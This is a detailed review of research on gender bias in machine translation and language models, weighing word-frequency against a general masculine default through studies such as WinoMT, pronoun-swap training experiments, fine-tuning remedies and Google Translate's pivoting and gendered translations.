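Attanasio and colleagues found the same pattern in Flan-T5 and mT0, two language models tuned to follow instructions. When mT0 translated sentences about people in stereotypically female jobs into Spanish, it gave the correct gender for 86 percent of the men but only 37 percent of the women. Flan-T5's figures were much closer, at 80 and 76 percent. Translations into German were also more accurate for men in these jobs. The researchers conclude that the models default to the masculine even when the stereotype is female. Their program found the occupation in only 39 to 70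 percent of the translations, depending on the model and language, so the exact figures are less certain than the pattern.

The pairs show how often the systems fail to use a feminine form for a worker called "she". Half of the pairs concern men's jobs and half women's. mBART got both sentences right in about 48 percent of the pairs for women's jobs and 29 percent of those for men's jobs. OPUS-MT's rates were 10 and 2 percent. All three systems in the 2025 study translated "librarian" correctly in the example above, but none ever wrote "la meccanica" for a mechanic called "she".

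Extra training on translation data barely changed how often the Llama-based models got both sentences right (13 percent for Llama 2, 12 percent for TowerBase). Instruction tuning then raised the rate to 37 percent and also weakened the masculine default in sentences without a cue. Accuracy for women on the full test rose from 23 to 52 percent, while accuracy for men fell from 78 to 73 percent. Part of the improvement for women may therefore have come from the model writing feminine forms more often in general, not only from better use of the pronoun.

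These results fit a general preference for the masculine, but they don't rule out that the systems follow the counts of each word, because "women's jobs" are defined by the American workforce and not by the text that the systems learned from. Suppose that Italian text, like Spanish text, uses the masculine more often for most of these jobs. A system that copied the counts for each noun would then write the masculine in nearly every case, just as a system with a general preference would. To tell the two apart, researchers need counts of the masculine and feminine forms of each noun in the text.

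### Common forms are easier to get right

In *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization* (2023), Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues counted masculine and feminine occupation words in German, Spanish and Hebrew. They chose 40 occupations, half held mostly by men and half mostly by women. Native speakers supplied masculine and feminine translations for each, such as "Arzt" and "Ärztin". The researchers then looked for these words in a sample of about a million sentences per language from OPUS, the collection behind OPUS-MT.

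The German sample contained 1,351 feminine forms. It had about 1,845 masculine forms for every 193 feminine ones, a ratio of 9.6 to 1, which implies roughly 12,900 masculine forms in total. This imbalance is very large, given that women hold most of the jobs in half the occupations on the list. It is also larger than the 6 to 1 that Müller-Spitzer and colleagues found in German press texts. Many of the masculine forms are probably generic, as many were in the press texts.

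Eluz and colleagues then had OPUS-MT translate WinoMT and calculated an F1 score for each form. The score for "Ärztin" depends on how many of the female physicians OPUS-MT translated as "Ärztin" or another feminine form on the list, and on how many of its uses of "Ärztin" were correct. Forms that were more common in the sample had higher scores, and the link was statistically significant in all three languages.

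Translation systems might avoid feminine forms because they are long, rather than directly because they are rare. The systems break less common words into pieces and write the pieces one after another. Feminine forms tend to have more pieces, partly because they are rarer and partly because they often have an extra ending, as in "Medizinerin" beside "Mediziner". Each extra piece gives the system another chance to make a mistake.

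At first the results seemed to support this. The gap in accuracy between the stereotyped and counter-stereotyped forms of a word tended to be larger when the forms differed more in their number of pieces, with correlations of about −0.4 in each language. (The sign is negative because the stereotyped form usually has fewer pieces.) But when Eluz and colleagues accounted for frequency, the number of pieces no longer had a detectable effect on accuracy. With only 45 to 67 pairs of words per language, a small effect could have gone undetected. They could still reasonably conclude that splitting isn't the main cause, especially as storing the occupation words whole made little difference in a later experiment.

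The link between frequency and accuracy is weaker evidence for word-by-word learning than it appears. The researchers calculated it for masculine and feminine forms together, and the masculine forms were usually more common. A system with only a general preference for the masculine would do well on masculine forms and badly on feminine ones, producing a similar correlation. A stricter test would compare feminine forms only with one another, to see whether the system uses common ones, such as "Krankenschwester" (female nurse), more reliably than rare ones.

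Murillo and colleagues found weak evidence that frequency matters even when the system has no gender to choose. When they reversed the direction and translated into genderless Basque, the system seemed to translate masculine sentences from Spanish slightly better than feminine ones, but the effect was not very systematic. Translations from English showed no consistent difference. The researchers suggest that the effect may arise because masculine forms are more frequent in Spanish text.

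Eluz and colleagues also trained OPUS-MT further, adjusting only its word embeddings, on short sentences that paired each occupation with both "He is the …" and "She is the …". The table gives the gaps before and after this training for the version that also stored the occupation words whole.

| Target language | ΔG before | ΔG after | ΔS before | ΔS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 9.6 | 1.1 | 12.5 | 21.7 |
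| Spanish | 16.4 | 14.0 | 16.7 | 18.2 |
| Hebrew | 12.3 | 10.4 | 40.4 | 40.7 |

Adjusting the embeddings without storing the words whole also lowered ΔG. ΔS rose for German and Spanish and fell slightly for Hebrew.

The German result suggests that a general preference for the masculine is separate from the associations of particular jobs. Training on balanced sentences almost removed the advantage for men, but the advantage for stereotyped roles grew. Some of this growth may come from existing stereotypes, which can affect more translations when a system writes the masculine less often, as expected from the relation between the two gaps. The growth is not inevitable, since similar training by Saunders and Byrne reduced both gaps in German.

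The experiment doesn't prove that counts cause the general preference, because the extra sentences balanced the masculine and feminine forms but also put a "he" or "she" right beside every occupation. The system may have learned to give more weight to the pronoun.

### When the speaker's voice supplies the gender

*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* most directly challenges the idea that models copy the counts of each word. It studies systems that translate recorded English speech into Spanish, French or Italian text. When a speaker says "I have become a student", the English words don't show the speaker's gender, but Italian requires either "diventato" (masculine) or "diventata" (feminine). The system can use the speaker's voice as a gender cue. The researchers don't recommend this, since a voice can mislead about a person's gender, but they wanted to know what determines which form a system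 produces.

The researchers examined two model designs, a Transformer and a Conformer, which process audio differently. Both were trained only on MuST-C, a public collection of translated TED talks, so they could count every form in the training text. In the Transformer analysis, the masculine share for the test words averaged 0.68 to 0.71, depending on the language.

Between 86 and 92 percent of the Transformer's feminine translations used the rarer form of the word, whereas a model that followed the count of each word should have used the more common form. The researchers conclude that systems learn that masculine forms are more common overall instead of copying the associations of each word. They present this as evidence against the view, which they attribute to Eluz and colleagues among others, that bias simply reflects the training data.

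The percentage is less informative than it looks because the masculine was the more common form for about 90 percent of the words in the test. A system that chose gender entirely from the voice would therefore use the rarer form in about 90 percent of its feminine translations. The result shows that a cue can override the counts, but the counts may still have an effect when there is no cue.

A fairer comparison is between words that were mostly masculine in the training text and words that were mostly feminine. Adding up the published figures for the three languages gives the following:

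| System | Mostly masculine words that came out feminine | Mostly feminine words that came out feminine |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 42% of 1,043 | 53% of 109 |
| Conformer | 34% of 1,028 | 48% of 113 |

Both systems used the feminine more often for words that were mostly feminine in the training data, as one would expect if the count of each word has some influence. The difference is modest, and few words were mostly feminine. Women may also have spoken a larger share of the sentences containing these words, which would produce a difference even if the counts had no effect.

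The Conformer's results support the researchers' conclusion better than the 86 to 92 percent figures do. The Conformer used the voice poorly and got only 39 to 50 percent of the feminine terms right, compared with 77 to 81 percent for the Transformer. With such a weak cue, a system that followed each word's count should have written the masculine nearly every time. But the Conformer also wrote feminine forms for about a quarter of the terms that referred to men. Something other than the word's count must have influenced those choices, perhaps a misreading of the voice or the other words in the sentence.

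The researchers also replaced the processed audio with zeros, so the decoder, the part that writes the translation, had only the words it had written so far. They compared the probabilities of the masculine and feminine forms. The Transformer's decoder gave the masculine an average probability of 0.74 to 0.81, higher than its share of the training text. The masculine "diventato" made up 57 percent of the uses of that word in training, but in one example the decoder alone gave it 85 percent. With the audio restored, the system gave 99 percent to the feminine "diventata".

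The jump from 57 to 85 percent is consistent with a general preference for the masculine on top of the word's own count. It also suggests that an imbalance can grow before the system picks its final word, although in theory training should only copy it. But the Conformer's decoder averaged just 0.63 to 0.64, below the masculine share in the same training text. The size of the preference, and even whether it exceeds the imbalance in the text, therefore depends on the system's design.

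Removing the audio is an imperfect way to measure a default. The systems' training included no such silence, so their probabilities may be unreliable. The decoder's own translation may also have contained a gender cue, such as a feminine adjective earlier in the sentence. This could partly explain why the Transformer's decoder favored the masculine less for terms that had been translated as feminine (0.58 to 0.71) than for those translated as masculine (0.85 to 0.88).

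The researchers compared the decoder with the training text only on average. They did not check whether it leaned further toward the masculine for words that were more often masculine in the training text. That would have been a better test of word-by-word learning than the comparison with the finished translations, because the voice would not have affected the result.

**Feminine forms depend more on evidence.** In another experiment, the researchers hid the parts of the recording that had most influenced the choice, up to a fifth of them. In the Transformer, this flipped 52 to 67 percent of the feminine translations but only 19 to 25 percent of the masculine ones, as one would expect if the masculine were the default. The difference was smaller in the Conformer. The most influential word was often "I", which has no gender in writing but refers to the speaker, whose voice is in the recording.

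Text translation shows a similar asymmetry. Attanasio and colleagues estimated how much the English pronoun contributed to the choice of form. In most of their comparisons, it contributed more when it was feminine, and little when the model got the gender wrong. Manna and colleagues examined attention weights, which measure how strongly a model draws on one word when processing another. In most of the models, feminine pronouns produced stronger and more concentrated attention than masculine ones, even though the study included only pairs that the models had translated correctly. Attention weights don't prove what caused a choice, but the audio experiment found the same imbalance by removing the evidence.

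### How both can be true

The two groups' findings conflict less than their debate suggests. Eluz and colleagues found that systems handle common forms better, and the voice study found that a strong cue can produce a rare form. A system could do both by starting with a default learned from its training text and changing it when a pronoun or a voice provides evidence against it.

The remaining question is whether the starting expectation comes from the particular word or from masculine forms in general. A sensible learner would use both, relying on the word's own record when there is plenty of it and on the general pattern when there isn't. A simple formula illustrates this:

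expected masculine share = (n × s + c × g) ÷ (n + c)

- n is the number of times the noun appears in the training text.
- s is the masculine share of those uses.
- g is the masculine share for occupation nouns in general.
- c is the weight of the general pattern, expressed as a number of uses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that g is 90 percent and c is 20. A noun that appears 1,000 times and is masculine in 40 percent of its uses has an expected masculine share of 41 percent, so the system writes the feminine. A noun with the same balance that appears only 10 times has an expected share of 73 percent, so the system writes the masculine. The system's choice changes at 80 uses. The formula shows how a general preference could turn a rare noun masculine while leaving a common one feminine, although neural networks don't calculate with it.

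This would fit the contrast between nurses and hairdressers in Spanish, and also the Hungarian test in which "very bad" before a job title made "he" more likely. It doesn't fit Google Translate's use of "she" for obscure building trades in 2018, because the system had little evidence about such titles and should have fallen back on "he".

The general pattern can't simply reflect the surplus of male words in the text, though. Saunders and Byrne trained three systems and counted the English training sentences that contained masculine words such as "he" and feminine words such as "woman". They also measured each system's ΔG before trying to reduce it.

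| Target language | Masculine sentences per feminine one in training | ΔG |
|---|---|---|
| German | 2.4 | 18.6 |
| Hebrew | 1.8 | 15.1 |
| Spanish | 1.1 | 36.7 |

The Spanish system was trained on the most balanced text and had by far the largest gap. Its training text came from the United Nations, where phrases such as "empower women" and "violence against women" raise the number of feminine sentences without mentioning any female professionals. Three systems are too few for a firm conclusion, and their training sets differed greatly in size and subject. But the example shows how a text can mention women often and still contain few examples of feminine job titles. If there is a general preference, it is more likely to come from the forms of nouns for people than from the overall ratio of "he" to "she".

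The evidence on pronouns is weaker. Zahraei and Emami found that "he" was always the most common pronoun, by the widest margin in sentences about leadership. This is compatible with a general preference for the masculine that context strengthens or weakens. But they had no counts from the training text, so the counts for the words in each context could explain the whole pattern.

To separate the two explanations properly, researchers would need to test many nouns that are mostly feminine in the training text, both common and rare, in sentences without any gender cue. Natural text contains few such nouns. Much of the argument for word-by-word learning relies on "nurse" because it is one of the few common occupation nouns that appear mostly in the feminine form. Researchers could create more test cases by editing the training text to make other nouns mostly feminine and then retraining the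 system.

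## What happens when the data or the system is changed

Changing the pronouns in a language model's training text changes which gender the model links with a job, so the text is a cause of gender bias, though not the only one. Researchers have removed most of the excess masculine forms from some systems' translations with one or two thousand extra training sentences, far too few to shift the overall balance of the training text. Google Translate has also changed references to women into masculine forms because it translated by way of English.

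Comparisons between existing systems can't show what causes the default, because the systems differ in too many ways. The three systems that Saunders and Byrne trained, for example, differed in the size, subject and language of their training text as well as in its gender balance. An experiment that changes only the pronouns removes these differences. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) note in *Pythia* that even the order of the training examples may affect a model's bias, so a strict test has to keep the order the same.

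Saunders and Byrne improved Google Translate's output without access to the system or its training text. They generated the other-gender forms of each word in a translation, then used their own system, trained on gender-balanced sentences, to choose among the versions. In Spanish this reduced ΔG, the gap between men and women on the WinoMT test, from 23.4 to 0.6. The method would work the same way whether the original errors came from web text, grammar or the design of the system, so its success doesn't help to show which of these caused them.

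### Swapping pronouns during training

Pythia is a family of English language models whose developers published the training text and its exact order along with the models. Biderman and colleagues used it for an experiment in four steps:

1. They took a saved copy of a model from late in its training, with 7 percent of the text still to come.
2. They replaced the masculine pronouns in the remaining text with feminine ones.
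3. They resumed training on this text, in the original order.
4. They compared the result with the ordinary model.

They did this with models of four sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also changed the last 21 percent of the text.

The main test used sentences from WinoBias, one of the two older tests that make up WinoMT, with the pronouns removed. One was "The mover greeted the librarian and asked the librarian where the books were." The model had to choose whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian". The score is the share of answers that match the stereotype, so 0.5 means no stereotyping.

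The score fell at every model size. The largest model moved from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites, while a general test of language ability showed little loss. Only the pronouns had changed, so changing them must have caused the shift.

The total number of each pronoun can't explain the reversal, though. If the original text had 1.8 "he"s for every "she", like the documents in Common Crawl, changing every "he" to "she" in the last 7 percent would lower the ratio for all of training only to about 1.5. The text at the end of training seems to have had more influence than its share of the total would suggest.

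The score also can't detect a male default. If half of the jobs are stereotypically female, a model that always answered "him" would match the stereotype half the time and score 0.5, the same as a model with no bias. Biderman and colleagues also found a fall on a second test of stereotypes, but the results fluctuated and they weren't sure the test was reliable.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, applied the same idea to a newer open model, OLMo 2, and targeted particular jobs. They looked for WinoBias sentences that the model got right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and wrong when it didn't. Then they returned to a slightly earlier point in training and edited the documents that mentioned those jobs. They changed "he" to "she" near jobs stereotyped as male, and "she" to "he" near jobs stereotyped as female. They ran each version three times because even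 identical training runs gave slightly different models.

Bias fell in both the 1-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models, and for both groups of jobs. For women's jobs, this means that adding "he"s to documents about a job weakens the job's link with women. This is the best direct evidence that the pronouns in text about an occupation affect what a model learns about it. The edits covered only 500 early training steps in the smaller model and 150 in the larger one, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be over a full training run.

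Nadkarni and colleagues stress that a cause need not be the only one, and that their own results suggest others. In a parallel experiment on facts, they removed the documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", from one stretch of training. The models then answered fewer questions correctly, but they were still 31 to 67 percentage points more accurate than if they had always given the most common answer. Documents from earlier in training may account for this remaining accuracy, and the same could be true of gender.

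Both experiments used only English and measured stereotypes. They support the third claim for links between jobs and genders, but they don't show whether more uses of "he" in the training text would make a translation system choose "he" more often in general.

### Artificial French with a known gender balance

Conti and Wisniewski (2023), in *Using Artificial French Data to Understand the Emergence of Gender Bias*, directly tested the effect of the overall balance between masculine and feminine nouns. They used a program that combined real French words at random according to a simple grammar to produce grammatical but nonsensical sentences. This let them set the exact share of feminine nouns and keep stereotypes out of the text. They trained small language models on 10,000 of these sentences, then used a probe, a separate program that predicts a noun's gender from the model's internal numbers.

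In the experiment on defaults, the feminine share ranged from 50 percent down to 10 percent in five steps, with twenty models at each step. The test nouns had appeared only in phrases that don't show gender, such as those with "chaque" (each), which is the same in the masculine and the feminine. The researchers measured

degree of bias = 2 × (predictions of the majority gender ÷ all predictions) − 1

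A score of 0 means an even split, 1 means the probe always predicted the more common gender, and −1 means it always predicted the rarer one.

The score hardly changed as feminine nouns became rarer, though it should have risen if a surplus of masculine forms created a general preference for the masculine. Models trained on text with the same gender balance ranged from favouring the common gender to favouring the rare one, and bias appeared even when the text was perfectly balanced.

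How often a noun was masculine or feminine did affect the predictions. Some nouns could take either gender, as "artiste" can in real French. When such a noun was feminine in 75 percent of its gendered uses, the probe predicted the feminine 61 percent of the time in phrases without a gender cue. The models therefore reproduced the imbalance in weaker form, whereas OPUS-MT strengthened the imbalances in its Spanish training text. When the phrase contained a cue, the predictions almost always matched it.

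The results support word-by-word learning, not a general preference. This is nearly the opposite of what *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* concludes from speech translation, but the artificial experiment is the weaker guide to real translation systems. Its models were tiny, with a vocabulary of about 740 words. The probe measures what a model's internal numbers contain, which may differ from the word the model would write. If a noun has never appeared with a gender, those numbers may contain no information about its gender, and the probe's prediction could be almost arbitrary. This might explain why the scores varied so much.

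### Extra training on balanced translations

Most experiments on translation systems use fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on new examples. Saunders and Byrne fine-tuned their three systems in several ways, and two of the versions differ almost only in gender. Both started with English training sentences with gendered words such as "he" or "woman". The researchers left these sentences unchanged for one version and swapped the masculine and feminine words for the other. The original system then translated each set of English sentences to make new training pairs.

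They also tried the same English sentences with their existing translations, and a set of 388 sentences made for the purpose, which paired each of 194 professions with both pronouns, as in "The engineer finished his work" and "The engineer finished her work". The table gives the number of masculine translations for every feminine one on WinoMT. WinoMT has equal numbers of men and women, so the ideal ratio is 1.

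| Extra training | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| Training sentences, existing translations | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Same English, translated by the system | 3.9 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| English with genders swapped, translated by the system | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 388 balanced sentences | 1.3 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 388 balanced sentences, none with a job from the test | 1.7 | 2.4 | 0.8 |

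Swapping the English genders lowered the ratio in all three languages when the system supplied the translations. This is fairly good evidence that the gender of the people in the training text affects the output.

In the Spanish system, however, the ratio fell from 5.4 to 4.0 even though the English training text was already nearly balanced and swapping the genders barely changed that. The overall balance therefore can't explain the drop. A likely reason is that the swap changed who the gendered words referred to. It would turn "violence against women" into "violence against men", but it would also give female pronouns to officials and other professionals.

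In German, the swapped sentences were mostly feminine, by about 2.4 to 1, but the system still produced three masculine forms for every feminine one. The new translations were probably part of the problem, because they came from a system that already favoured masculine forms and may have translated many of the women in the swapped English as men.

Training on the existing translations, which weren't balanced by gender, worked at least as well as training on the swapped sentences in every language. Saunders and Byrne suggest that the existing translations reinforced the gendered examples already in the training text. Extra training on text with more men than women made the system's translations less masculine, so an improvement after balanced training may not come from the balance.

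The 388 made-up sentences had by far the strongest effect. Most of that effect remained when the sentences included none of the jobs in the test, so the systems must have learned something more general than the gender of particular jobs. They may have learned to give the pronoun more weight, or simply to write the feminine more often. The same uncertainty applies to the short balanced sentences that Iluz and colleagues used. The extra training also lowered general translation quality by 0.9 to 1.9 BLEU points.

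Later work avoided much of that loss. In *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation*, Naik, Rarrick and Chowdhary (2023) swapped the gender on both sides of real training pairs. They chose short sentences with one profession and one gendered pronoun, changed the pronoun in the English, and used software to change the profession and the words that agree with it in the translation. They then trained the system on both the original and swapped pairs. For their best all-round systems, they also included the 388 sentences and a random sample of ordinary text.

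| | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the original training | 76.9 million | 134.7 million | 35.1 million |
| Pairs in the extra training | 1,001 | 1,907 | 1,929 |
| WinoMT accuracy, before and after | 56% → 79% | 54% → 75% | 41% → 60% |
| ΔG, before and after | 18.3 → −4.5 | 10.3 → −7.1 | 32.2 → −0.2 |

In Spanish, about 13 extra pairs per million in the original training data were enough to turn an advantage for men into a small advantage for women. Such a small addition can't noticeably change how often masculine forms appear in the training text overall. The original text could still have caused the masculine surplus, but developers can evidently remove most of that surplus without rebalancing the text. Naik and colleagues also had no version trained on the same sentences without the swap, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from balancing the genders.

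The accuracy figures overstate how well the new systems handle gender. In "The hairdresser shouted at the driver because she crashed the car", the driver is a woman and the hairdresser's gender is unknown. The original French system made both masculine, and the fine-tuned one made both feminine. WinoMT counts the fine-tuned system's translation as correct because it checks only the driver's gender. Naik and colleagues saw this pattern often in all three languages, and suspect that the systems match the gender of any pronoun in the sentence, regardless of whom it refers to.

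Their French systems also began to translate "she" as "il" (he), which the original system didn't do. This error came directly from training pairs in which the software had changed the pronoun in the English but not in the French. For example, "If the client does not like the photograph, she pays nothing" was paired with "il ne paie rien". A surplus of "he" may also have contributed indirectly. The sampled sentences had about three times as many "he"s as "she"s, so the faulty swaps produced far more pairs of "she" with "il" than of "he" with "elle", and the systems didn't make the opposite error.

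### Teaching a translator to write "one"

All of these experiments test translation out of English, and nearly all the WinoMT sentences contain a gender cue. Zahraei and Emami tested a remedy for translation into English when the source leaves a pronoun's gender open. They fine-tuned mBART-50, a neural translator, on examples whose English translations use "one" in such cases. The translation of the Turkish for "My daughter and my son are working, and he or she is tired" would end with "one is tired".

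The researchers expanded 1,810 original examples to 5,430 by varying the order, punctuation and structure. The untuned mBART-50 almost never gave a neutral translation where the test required one. The test also includes sentences where the context settles the gender. The tuned version got 88 percent of the whole test right, compared with 35 percent for the 2023 version of GPT-4 and 23 percent for Google Translate. It also did well in Estonian and Azerbaijani, which were not in its extra training, and a version tuned only on Indonesian reached 78 percent.

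The comparison favours the tuned model, because it was trained on the kind of answer that scores well on the test. "One is tired" is also awkward English, and general quality fell slightly. But mBART-50's original training text was unchanged, including any surplus of "he". From a few thousand examples, the model learned to use an alternative to "he" and "she", even in new languages.

### One language model at three stages

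The Tower models allow a similar comparison for a large language model, because TowerBase is Llama 2 with further training and TowerInstruct is TowerBase with further training. When Manna and colleagues measured prior bias, Llama 2 and TowerBase both chose the masculine about 85 percent of the time, or almost six times for every feminine form. The large amount of monolingual and parallel text used to train TowerBase made no difference. Tuning on sample translation tasks then cut the ratio to about three to one in TowerInstruct.

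Instruction tuning also adds data, so the fall after tuning doesn't show that the default is unrelated to data. If the sample translations contained more feminine job nouns than the earlier text, the fall would be evidence that text affects the default. The tuning also changed the format of the requests and gave the model more practice at following instructions. To find out which of these mattered, researchers could tune TowerBase twice on the same tasks, once with mostly masculine answers and once with balanced ones.

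In the part of the network that responded most strongly to "she", the attention weight on the pronoun rose from 0.11 in Llama 2 to 0.17 in TowerBase, but TowerBase was no better at using the pronoun in its translations. The weight rose only slightly, to 0.19, in TowerInstruct, whose translations of sentences about women were much more accurate. Manna and colleagues infer that tuning helped the model to use a signal it already had. This could explain the improvement in sentences with "she", but it doesn't explain why masculine forms also became less common in sentences with "they".

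TowerInstruct, a model tuned on translation tasks, still had a strong male default when Rescigno and colleagues tested it on TED talks. They propose another kind of later training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse translations. They suggest that their annotated sentences could supply the pairs, but they did not test this.

### Translating by way of English

In pivot translation, a system translates between two languages through a third, usually English. The third language can erase a gender that the source made clear. Kayser-Bril found this in *Female historians and male nurses do not exist*, a test of Google Translate for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that reports on automated systems. The test covered the masculine and feminine forms of 11 occupations in German, Italian, Polish, Spanish and French, each translated into the other four languages, for a total of 440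 translations.

Google Translate got 182 of them wrong, or 41 percent, and the great majority of the errors turned a feminine form into a masculine one. For example, it translated the German "die Präsidentin", a female president, into Italian as "il presidente" instead of "la presidente", which differs only in the article.

A Google spokesperson explained that the company often lacks enough parallel text for a pair of languages, so the system "bridges" through a language that has plenty of text with both, most commonly English. On this account the translation had two steps:

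1. German to English: "die Präsidentin" becomes "the president", which can be a man or a woman.
2. English to Italian: "the president" becomes "il presidente".

Bridging also produced a mistake unrelated to gender. The French "le chef" (the boss) became "leader" in English and then "der Führer" in German, a word strongly associated with Hitler.

A surplus of masculine forms in web text could not have caused the loss of gender in the first step. It could have caused the masculine choice in the second step, as could the generic masculine. But even if Italian text used "il presidente" and "la presidente" equally often, the system would have no information about this president's gender, and a random choice would be wrong half the time. A system that translated directly from German could keep the feminine, however common the masculine form was in web text.

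Some errors replaced a masculine form with a feminine one. The German "der Krankenpfleger", a male nurse, became the French "l'infirmière", a female nurse. When pivoting through English drops the gender of the source word, the system chooses one as it would for any English sentence, usually the masculine, but the feminine for nurses.

One of the article's main examples is doubtful. Google Translate turned the German "vier Historikerinnen und Historiker", four historians with both women and men named, into the Spanish "cuatro historiadores". Kayser-Bril translates this as "four male historians", but Spanish traditionally uses the masculine plural for mixed groups too. The translation drops the explicit mention of women, though a human translator might have written the same, whatever the balance of men and women on the web.

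The errors also varied by source language. The Polish "kierowniczka" (female director) came out correctly in all four other languages, while the corresponding feminine words in German, Italian, Spanish and French became masculine. Perhaps the system first translated the Polish word into an English word that shows gender, such as "manageress". Kayser-Bril also notes that translations can be better in longer texts, especially when nearby words are feminine. The test is several years old, and a large language model can translate from German to Italian without writing an English version first.

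Pivoting can also add a gender that the source sentence lacks. If a system translated Turkish into Spanish through English, "o bir doktor" would have to become "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor", and the Spanish noun would probably match that pronoun's gender. A surplus of "he" in English text could therefore affect the Spanish noun even if the Spanish text were balanced.

### Showing both translations

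Google's decision in 2018 to show two translations left the web as it was and changed how the system produces and displays its answers. It first covered single English words translated into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and phrases and sentences translated from Turkish into English. Johnson (2018), in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, describes three steps for Turkish:

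1. A classifier, trained on thousands of examples that people had rated, decides whether the sentence leaves the gender open. A list of pronouns wouldn't be enough, because Turkish can omit them. "Biliyor mu?" can mean "Does he know?" or "Does she know?" Google estimated that about 10 percent of Turkish queries qualified.
2. The translation system produces a feminine and a masculine version. To make this possible, the engineers sorted the parallel text into pairs with feminine words, masculine words and neither, and trained the system with a tag at the start of the sentence that requests a gender.
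3. A final check compares the two versions. Google shows both only if each has the right gender and they are otherwise identical. If even the wording differs slightly, the user gets the single default translation.

The system could therefore translate "o bir doktor" as "she is a doctor" once the engineers added a way to request the feminine form. Web text can make "he" the more likely pronoun, but showing only the more likely translation was a product decision.

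The feature doesn't remove the preference, since the system still has a default for sentences without a tag. More than two years after the launch, Kayser-Bril found that "developer" produced both a masculine and a feminine French translation, while "the developer" produced only the masculine. Even "the developer is a woman" was translated with a masculine noun. A surplus of masculine forms of "developer" in the text could explain why the error was masculine, but not why the system failed to use the gender cue "woman".

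Coverage is still limited. According to an older version of Google's help page *Get gendered translations*, Google Translate offered both feminine and masculine forms for single words in several languages, and for short phrases and sentences in fewer. According to the June 2026 version, the feature was still restricted to certain languages and lengths of text and didn't yet work with all of Google Translate's options. When Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues tried Finnish sentences about a doctor and a nurse in February 2025, they got only one translation, more than four years after Google had extended the feature to Finnish.
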